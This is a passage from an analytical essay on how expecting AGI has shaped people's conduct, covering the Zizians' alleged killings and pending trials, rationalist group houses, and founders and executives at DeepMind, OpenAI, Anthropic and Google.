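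Brennan attributes the violence to another of the group's ideas, an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions), according to which they should always escalate when someone threatened them. The policy has some logic, because nobody has much to gain from threatening a person who is certain to fight back, but it can be disastrous for those who follow it. If fighting harms them ten times as much as giving in, always fighting leaves them better off only if it makes threats less than a tenth as common. It also deters only people who know about it, and a border agent who stops a car doesn't know which decision theory the driver holds.

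Brennan has much less evidence about the Zizians than about the other two groups. There are no former Zizians to interview, and members tend to drop their old friends, so Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative. Members have also stayed loyal. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that when three of them asked a Maryland court to let them prepare their defence together, each told the judge that they didn't need protecting from the others.

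### Six deaths and no verdicts

The deaths began with a dispute over rent. Several members of the group lived on a California property owned by an elderly man, Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them. In November 2022, a few days before the eviction was due, one of them allegedly stabbed him through the chest with a samurai sword. Lind shot two of his attackers, killing one, Emma Borhanian. On New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of LaSota's friend Michelle Zajko, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, border agents in Vermont stopped a car that Teresa Youngblut was driving. In the gunfight that followed, the agent David Maland died, and another agent killed Youngblut's companion, Felix Bauckholt.

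So two of the six dead were members of the group, killed by the people they were fighting. Nobody has yet stood trial for any of the deaths, as far as public reports up to mid-November 2026 show:

- In Vermont, Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers have argued that there are reasons to doubt the official account of the shooting, according to Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*. The hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year, and the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence, as Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported.
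- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with her parents' murder in June 2026 and said that she had not acted alone.
- In California, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham have pleaded not guilty to trying to murder Lind, and face murder charges over Borhanian's death even though Lind fired the shot. Maximilian Snyder has pleaded not guilty to murdering Lind. These pleas come from a summary of the cases in HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*.
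- LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. In November she chose to represent herself, as reported by Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*.

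Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. The state charged all three with trespassing and with gun and drug offences. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that the state case was suspended in August 2026 and that Blank is free. Ngo is a conservative activist who is openly hostile to the group, but he gives details of the proceedings that other outlets do not.

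The accused reject most of this account. LaSota's lawyers say she does not use the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Zajko wrote in an open letter in April 2025, "I didn't murder my parents." She has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself, but CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* reports that the medical examiner ruled the deaths homicides. Zajko also claims the authorities arrested the group in Maryland to keep them from clearing Youngblut, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

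Any account of why these people died is provisional until the trials. The prosecutors' version includes ordinary motives, and people with no interest in decision theory have killed for similar reasons. Lind was evicting his tenants and was the main witness against them when he died. Zajko had fallen out with her parents, and hours before the shooting her mother texted her to say she was sorry about the rift.

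Brennan thinks the case of Snyder, the man accused of killing Lind, shows that the ideas are powerful on their own, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, nobody was depriving him of sleep or keeping him from his friends. But Read reports that Snyder had applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut two months before the killing, so although he may never have been under LaSota's control, he did not get all his ideas online.

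### Benton House and the Center for Applied Rationality

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, aimed to recruit talented young rationalists. It was also demanding. Mike Blume, a resident, arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, like many of the people who later got into trouble elsewhere. He believed the cause was overwhelmingly important, and on mornings when he felt tired, he told himself that the "lightcone" (rationalist slang for the whole future of the observable universe) depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program.

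He did learn, and he became less depressed. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. Other people from similar groups remember learning to drive, getting a first programming job, helping someone immigrate, and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

Blume's story supports the defenders' claim that the belief makes people work harder, and it is more persuasive than the example of a driven founder because Blume had been doing so little before. But it is one man's memory, and being around other people or having a regular routine might have helped him just as much. He also said that people who work this hard eventually burn out.

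CFAR is a harder case because its staff work on psychology, as Leverage's did, inventing techniques for thinking better. But they mostly test a new technique on outside volunteers for about an hour, and keep it only if workshop participants seem happier and better off. Brennan concedes that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy, but thinks its problems were never nearly as bad as Leverage's.

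Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, gave a much darker account in a 2021 essay that Read quotes. She said that people around CFAR and Yudkowsky's institute had suffered psychotic breaks involving demons, and that those with power would "debug" their subordinates. She felt herself drifting away from old friends and family who did not see how important the work was. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander replied that the real problem was a separate circle around a former head of the institute. He said Taylor belonged to this circle and that it had encouraged drug use and paranoia. Taylor disputed his version. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right, but CFAR is clearly a weaker example of a healthy group than Brennan's article suggests.

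### Building a dome or discussing the last chip

When Brennan asked people what they did all day, members of troubled groups described endless talk about philosophy, psychology and one another. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign you would let your comrades down in future. People in healthier groups wrote papers for the public, learned to program or built a giant dome in the desert. Brennan concludes that groups do better when their work brings them into contact with the outside world.

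A plausible reason for this is that a team that writes software regularly finds out it was wrong, because a program either runs or it doesn't. A group that spends five hours discussing a member's hidden motives has nothing to check its conclusion against, and each session can make a small quarrel seem deeper and harder to resolve. Practical work also takes people out of the house. One interviewee answered "You leave the house regularly" when asked how people could tell that their project wasn't a cult.

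Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a group in crisis has to talk about its feelings and gets little else done. Brennan also knew how each group had turned out before asking about its routine, and long, tense conversations are part of what makes a group look dysfunctional. Only the comparison inside Leverage avoids some of these problems. Members of Black Lotus built a large camp together, but this did not protect them from Dill. The interviewee who proposed the pattern did not think it fitted the Zizians either, though Brennan is inclined to think it does.

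### What the expectation of AGI contributed

Brennan describes how expecting AGI can lead to all that talk. Many rationalists think that AGI will arrive very soon and will cause human extinction unless someone makes a heroic effort. If they are right, there seems little point in becoming a nurse or a novelist. But most people lack the skills for AI safety research or AI policy, especially those who arrive with serious problems in their own lives. Some collect rejections or drift from one small grant to the next. Others join whatever project will have them, and some of those projects are dysfunctional.

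Someone in this position may decide that only her procrastination or her trauma keeps her from helping to save the world. She will then put up with almost any treatment that promises to fix it, including ten hours of questions about her motives. The interviewees tended to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about psychology, but the two are hard to separate here. Even if the theory of psychology did the damage, the forecast about AI gave people a reason to submit to it.

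It is also relevant to the charge of passivity. Someone who gives up on nursing because of AGI, and then cannot find useful work on AGI, does less about present problems and nothing about future ones. Brennan gives no figures for how often this happens.

The forecast may also have made people feel too important. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that they had found "a story in which they matter", and that it justified strange behaviour. Such a story can make a traffic stop or an argument about the washing-up seem momentous. According to Brennan, researchers at Leverage also saw themselves as heroes, and thought the fate of humanity or of all sentient life depended on small details of their days. But the Zizians cared at least as much about animals as about AI, and LaSota's rage at meat-eaters does not depend on any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

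Most of the other explanations apply to people who have never thought about AGI. Many members of the troubled groups had a mental illness, a history of abuse or nowhere else they could afford to live in an expensive city. Transgender people were especially common among these vulnerable members, often because their families had cut them off, and a group that accepted them could feel like a refuge. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, rationalist and otherwise, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation. She thinks a major reason is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Blume's case shows that vulnerable people do not always come to harm, but the group he joined wanted him to get a job.

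Read blames the rationalists' programme of self-improvement, which he says attracts people who feel inadequate and want to change, and teaches them not to dismiss an argument just because it sounds crazy. He thinks its real origins are in Scientology and the Californian self-help movements of the 1960s and 1970s. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists have concluded that society is badly wrong about things such as building self-improving AI, so they distrust the usual experts, but many can't work everything out for themselves and look for another authority. AI does have a role in her explanation, but any strong conviction that the experts are wrong could have the same effect.

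Belief that AGI was coming was at most one cause among several. It was marginal at Black Lotus and mostly in the background at Leverage. It was more prominent among the Zizians, since it brought LaSota to the Bay Area and into the institutions she came to hate. But thousands of people have moved there to work on AI without hurting anyone.

### A church with almost no congregation

Way of the Future had a religious doctrine about AI but did not become a high-demand group, which suggests that such doctrine is not enough to produce one. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded it in 2015 as a church for worshipping a godhead based on AI. WIRED reported in 2017 that its bylaws gave him almost complete control until he died or resigned.

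The church seems to have achieved very little. Levandowski dissolved it at the end of 2020 and gave all its money, $175,172, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. TechCrunch found that tax filings showed the same balance in 2017. A group living off its followers' savings would normally have money coming in and going out. Levandowski said in 2023 that he was reviving the church.

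This is only weak evidence that worshipping AI is harmless, because a church needs a congregation before it can mistreat one.

### The missing base rate

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces, rape and murder happen in all sorts of communities, but they attract more attention when somebody has a philosophical theory to justify them. Rationalists also write a great deal, so Read could reconstruct much of the Zizians' history from blog posts and warnings that other rationalists had published. If a yoga studio went wrong in the same way, the only record might be the memories of a few unhappy former students.

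Nobody has the numbers to test this. The half-dozen groups that Brennan mentions as developing very strange beliefs would be one in ten if there were 60 rationalist houses, camps and organisations, but one in a hundred if there were 600. Even the true rate would mean little without the rate for similar groups of young, ambitious people who do not expect AGI. Brennan points out that many Bay Area groups with no connection to rationalism, from the Esalen Institute to a practice called Circling, also become obsessed with the workings of the mind, but does not estimate how many of them harm their members.

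The six deaths do not settle the matter either. The number is shocking for such a small circle, but the deaths all involve the same few people, so they count as one violent group when estimating a rate. From a single case, a researcher cannot tell whether a community is unusually prone to violence or was unlucky.

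## What believing technologists have done with their work and money

Most technologists who expect the Singularity have never lived in a group house or taken part in a demon removal. They have ordinary careers, and a few are very rich. The best-documented cases are people who founded organisations, and nearly all of them responded to their belief by doing more.

### The Singularity Institute and Singularity University

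The Singularity Institute depended heavily on Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, whom Hughes names as its principal backer. Thiel may not have been much of a believer, though his donations look like a believer paying for preparation. In an interview quoted in the forum post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he said that nobody had a clue how to make AGI friendly, but also that he thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. He also funded research on ageing and plans for floating city-states, and in 2012 he was the main financier of a group backing Ron Paul for president.

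It is hard to say what the institute's supporters got for their money. By 2011 it had been working for a decade. That year Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder sympathetic to the institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn replied that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which AI developers he had met did not always know about. Tallinn took the problem seriously enough to fund other people's research on AI safety. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

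Kurzweil and Diamandis launched Singularity University in 2009 on a NASA research campus, with backing from Google and other companies. According to Hughes, entrepreneurs soon paid tens of thousands of dollars to meet one another and potential investors there, and learned to see their own businesses as key to the coming millennium. The Big Think piece had expressed concern that an adviser to this programme was giving young people an excuse to let others do the inventing, but the programme's customers seem to have taken the opposite message. Still, someone who spends that much on a course for entrepreneurs probably already wanted to start a company, so the fees are poor evidence that Kurzweil's forecast made anyone more ambitious.

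### DeepMind's two steps

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and spoke that August at the Singularity Institute's annual Summit in San Francisco. *DeepMind and Google*, a profile excerpt in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, describes him stalling partway through his first sentence before he could say "AGI", a term few serious researchers used then. He and his co-founder Shane Legg met Thiel through the Summit, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors.

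TIME reports that in a 2011 interview Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, and said the chance that it would wipe people out soon after reaching human level was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He was therefore helping to build something he thought might kill everyone. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers" and he thought being comfortable with it was an important quality. If he chose colleagues this way, DeepMind's early staff were selected for being comfortable with the subject, so we can't infer from their success whether the belief made them work harder.

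Hassabis gave most of his account of his own motives later. In McDowell (2026), a transcript of a talk at Stanford, he recalled telling investors that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He had earlier told the Observer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change and energy, among other subjects. This plan defers every other problem until intelligence is solved.

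Horgan asked in 2008 what engineers who dreamed of superintelligence were doing for the world's problems, and DeepMind's work since then includes two good answers. Soon after its AlphaGo program beat a champion Go player in 2016, DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in fifty years of experiments. DeepMind predicted some 200 million and gave them away, and Hassabis says that about three million researchers now use them. More recently, DeepMind built a hurricane model. AFP reported in November 2026 that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people on a threatened coast an extra day to leave.

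It is less clear whether they needed to believe in the Singularity to do this work. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has also built AI weather models, and its meteorologists did not have to expect the Singularity to do so. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had wanted to work on AI since he was a teenager reading science fiction, and would have done it in a university if the company had failed. His ambition and his forecast about AI developed together, so nobody can say how hard he would have worked with only one of them.

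The forecast may have mattered most when things were going badly. DeepMind first tried to teach a program to play Pong using only the pixels on the screen. For months the program couldn't win a point. The founders were taking no salary, and their money, a couple of million dollars, was running out. Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. A founder who thought AGI was a century away would have found it easier to conclude that he was too early and give up.

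### OpenAI and the argument from inevitability

The motives of OpenAI's founders are better documented because a lawsuit made their emails public. On 25 May 2015, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, with staff paid like those at a successful start-up.

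In Hughes's account of fatalism, someone who thinks AI is inevitable has little reason to act. Altman thought it was inevitable, but he emailed Musk to propose a huge project because he believed it mattered who built AI first. The email is stronger evidence than an interview today would be, since he was not writing for the public. But he was asking Musk, a very rich man, for support, and he knew Musk was worried about Google.

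The public launch that December was more restrained. OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and just as hard to imagine how much good or harm it could do. Musk, Thiel, Altman and other donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They also wrote that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce that wording, but the version on OpenAI's site today omits "safely". The change may be only stylistic, but it is a reason to look for founders' motives in documents from the time.

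By 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control the company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. They said that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, and that it made no sense to let Musk become the dictator instead. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their own decisions. OpenAI, which is Musk's opponent in court, now says he left because he didn't get majority equity and full control. In another email, quoted in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Brockman hoped to make the field about "humanity winning" rather than any one company.

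These people evidently believed that AGI was possible and that the stakes were enormous. They also wanted money and power, and sometimes admitted it. Two founders discussed the risk of dictatorship in private, which is hard to explain if the mission was only a cover for greed. But the group also needed the prospect of equity, which suggests that belief was not their only motive.

### What changed after Hughes's puzzle

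In 2012, Hughes was puzzled that people who expected an AI catastrophe did so little about it, even though some had believed for a decade that everyone might die.

Part of the answer may be that hardly anyone offered them work on the problem. Legg said in 2011 that much more money was needed, but that the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the study of AGI's risks to stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes.

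In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. A few years later he was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation gave millions of dollars to the institute he had criticised, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million. In 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, where his wife is president. As money like this arrived, jobs also became available, some of them extremely well paid.

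This makes the growth in effort harder to interpret. If a thousand people work on AI safety today and fifty did in 2012, some of the increase must come from people who already believed and later found paid work in the field. Others may have taken an interesting job first and picked up the belief from colleagues.

Salary is a less plausible motive for protest. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop building more powerful AI, and others did the same outside DeepMind's office in London. Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic in 2026 to warn the public. Hughes had suggested that believers rarely lived near anyone who shared their fears. That is no longer true in San Francisco or London, where his explanation would predict more protest. But protesters are still few compared with the people who say AI could cause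 human extinction, so part of his puzzle remains unexplained.

### What executives say about the climate

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued explicitly for leaving a problem to AI. At a conference in Washington in October 2024, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy without missing its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he answered that the world would miss them anyway, "because we're not organized to do it". He granted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

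The first half of Schmidt's remark was about politics, and anyone who has watched governments miss their climate targets could agree with it, whatever they expect from AI. But his confidence in the second half came from his view of the technology. TechSpot quotes him calling AI "the arrival of an alien intelligence" and saying that conservation would not be enough.

His conclusion doesn't follow even if he is right that the world will miss its targets. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, so missing the targets narrowly is better than missing them badly. Governments could also encourage AI while requiring data centres to pay for new clean power. Axios' *AI's race for the planet* (2024) objected that disasters could pile up faster than AI can help, leaving no time to try anything else.

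Axios noted that Schmidt has also given money to environmental causes for years. He was still working on the problem, at least as a donor, while advising everyone else to defer it. Altman is a similar case. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes a 2024 essay in which Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI and abundant energy would make possible. Becker treats this attitude as a form of climate denial. Yet in 2021 Altman put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from fusion. He may not have been thinking of the climate, since fusion would power data centres as well as replace coal, but people who have left a problem to future AI don't usually spend that much on it now.

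Elsayed-Ali points out that Google and Microsoft advertise their use of AI for sustainability while Google's own emissions have risen by 48 per cent and Microsoft's by 29 per cent over a few years. Competition for customers would push them to build data centres even if nobody there expected AGI, but executives who share Schmidt's view will find it easier to approve new ones.

Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* quotes Thiel as saying that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change, way too little thinking about AI", but does not say where or when he said it. Taken at face value, the remark calls for moving attention from climate change to AI, but Thiel had other reasons to want less talk about the climate. Axios' *Peter Thiel talks fracking and globalization* found him hard to pin down on whether climate change was a big problem, although he had invested in alternative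 energy. Someone who doubts that the climate is in danger would want people to worry about something else, whether or not AGI was coming.

Thiel's later conduct is hard to fit into a simple account of how belief affects what people do. In a September 2025 lecture reported by SpaceDaily, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded.

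### The tools that nobody built

In a paper described in Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that AI researchers treat AGI as their highest goal, and therefore try to build machines that replace people instead of tools that make people's skills more valuable. Acemoglu told Axios that some researchers had proposed such tools from the start, but that the field never took up the idea.

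Their modest example of the alternative is a voice chatbot that developers added to a food delivery app in China in 2024. Deaf and hard-of-hearing delivery workers had been at a disadvantage because they could not easily talk to customers. After the chatbot was added, they did as well as their colleagues. The economists also stress that new technology can create occupations. Autor has found that six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940.

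But the economists give two reasons why companies prefer to replace people: the AGI vision and the desire to cut costs. Supermarkets, for example, didn't need a belief in superintelligence to install self-service tills. The economists also want to change American tax law, which treats spending on machines more generously than spending on workers. If that reform would help much, ordinary incentives must cause much of the problem.

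Testing how much the vision matters would require comparing AI companies whose founders expect AGI with others that sell to the same customers, to see which build more tools for replacing workers. DeepMind doesn't fit the economists' argument well, because its AlphaFold is close to what they are asking for. It saves biologists years of laboratory work and lets them study questions they could not have attempted before. The coding systems that AI companies sell fit the argument better, because they began by helping programmers and now do much of the programming.

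### Leaving university and not saving

Some students who left Harvard and MIT because of AGI took jobs in AI, Victoria Feng reported in Forbes in August 2025. Alice Blair, who had started at MIT in 2023, was afraid she would not live to graduate. She took permanent leave and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might deceive the people using them. His brother, roommate and girlfriend had also taken leave and were working at OpenAI.

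All of them had stopped studying but were still working. They had diverted their effort, and probably increased it too, since most undergraduates do not have full-time jobs. They may also have made a reasonable calculation. Suppose that two more years at university would make a student 20 per cent more productive for the rest of her career. If she has 40 working years left, she should finish, because 38 years at the higher rate equal about 46 at the lower one. If she expects AI to take over her work in seven years, she does better to leave now, because finishing would leave her only five years at the higher rate, which equal six at the lower one. The break-even point is 12 years. If AGI comes later than that, she will wish she had stayed, although she might be able to go back.

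In the same month, Matteo Wong reported in The Atlantic that Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, puts no money into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, adding that if people did survive, everything would be automated by the time he retired. Musk reached a similar conclusion from an optimistic forecast. He said on Diamandis's podcast in January 2026 that nobody needed to save for retirement ten or twenty years from now, because AI would make everyone so well off.

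None of these men has given up. Soares published a book with Yudkowsky in September 2025 calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and spent months promoting it. Hendrycks runs a busy organisation, and Musk runs several. Their attitude to saving for retirement suggests that they believe what they say about the future. Such evidence of sincerity is useful because many people in the industry have a product to sell.

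People who really had withdrawn would be much harder to find. Feng and Wong were writing about AI and talked to people connected with AI organisations. A student who read the same forecasts, dropped out and spent the year playing video games in his parents' house would have had no organisation to put him in touch with a reporter, and he might not have told his parents why he dropped out.

### Whether the added effort does any good

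Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously, and then built some of the most powerful AI in the world. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, which are too expensive for a university to build. Anthropic also hoped that a leading company could influence the rest of the industry and the government. It has called this a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for people who care about safety to be at the frontier. Altman made essentially the same argument to Musk in 2015, and his company, OpenAI, is now one of Anthropic's rivals.

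On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than a thousand people signed within a week. According to The Next Web, they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down, and the number of signatures is weak evidence about what the company should do instead.

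A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if an existing company builds superintelligence first and 10 per cent if a more careful newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to about 16.7 per cent. But a new competitor may also make every company, including itself, hurry. If that adds two percentage points to the risk from each company, the total is 18.7 per cent and joining the race still helps, but if it adds five points, the total is 21.7 per cent and joining makes things worse.

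With these numbers, the newcomer does good only if the extra competition it creates adds less than about 3.3 points of risk. Nobody knows how much it actually adds. Anthropic can argue that it publishes safety research, which also lowers the risk from its rivals. Its critics can argue that people whose fortunes depend on a company tend to overrate its caution and underrate the pressure it puts on others. Both are probably right, but neither argument settles whether the bet is a good one.

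The history of the laboratories gives the critics some support. The Singularity Institute's conference helped DeepMind find funding. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared Google and DeepMind, and people who distrusted OpenAI's leaders later started Anthropic. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys teasing Yudkowsky, and a great deal of progress came from researchers who had never read him. But people who worked hard to make superintelligence safe quite possibly also brought it closer. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories and wants regulation that can keep up with them, though his own laboratory is competing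 too.

### The believers nobody has heard of

Hassabis is famous partly because his program eventually won a point at Pong. If it had kept losing until the money ran out, his belief and effort would have been the same, but few people outside his field would know his name. Other founders who in 2010 expected AGI must have failed and gone back to ordinary jobs. Judging the belief by the founders who succeeded overstates how productive it was, much as judging it by the Zizians overstates how dangerous it was.

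Prominent people's reasons for talking about the Singularity have also changed over time. In 2010 Hassabis risked looking foolish by saying "AGI" on stage. In May 2026 he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, reports that Google chose that ending after some debate. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and that society has only a few years to prepare. He seems to have believed much the same thing for decades. But someone who knew only the 2026 speech could not tell whether he believed what he said or was only promoting Google, and most executives have no record from 2010 to compare with what they say now.

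Founders and billionaires also have choices that other believers lack. A programmer with a mortgage who expects AGI in five years can't start a laboratory or buy into a fusion company. She can change jobs, work more or less, or carry on as before and worry. Far more believers are like her than like Hassabis. If a thousand engineers had taken up the belief in 2010, and three had founded laboratories while two hundred lost interest in their work, almost everything written about them since would have been about the three founders.
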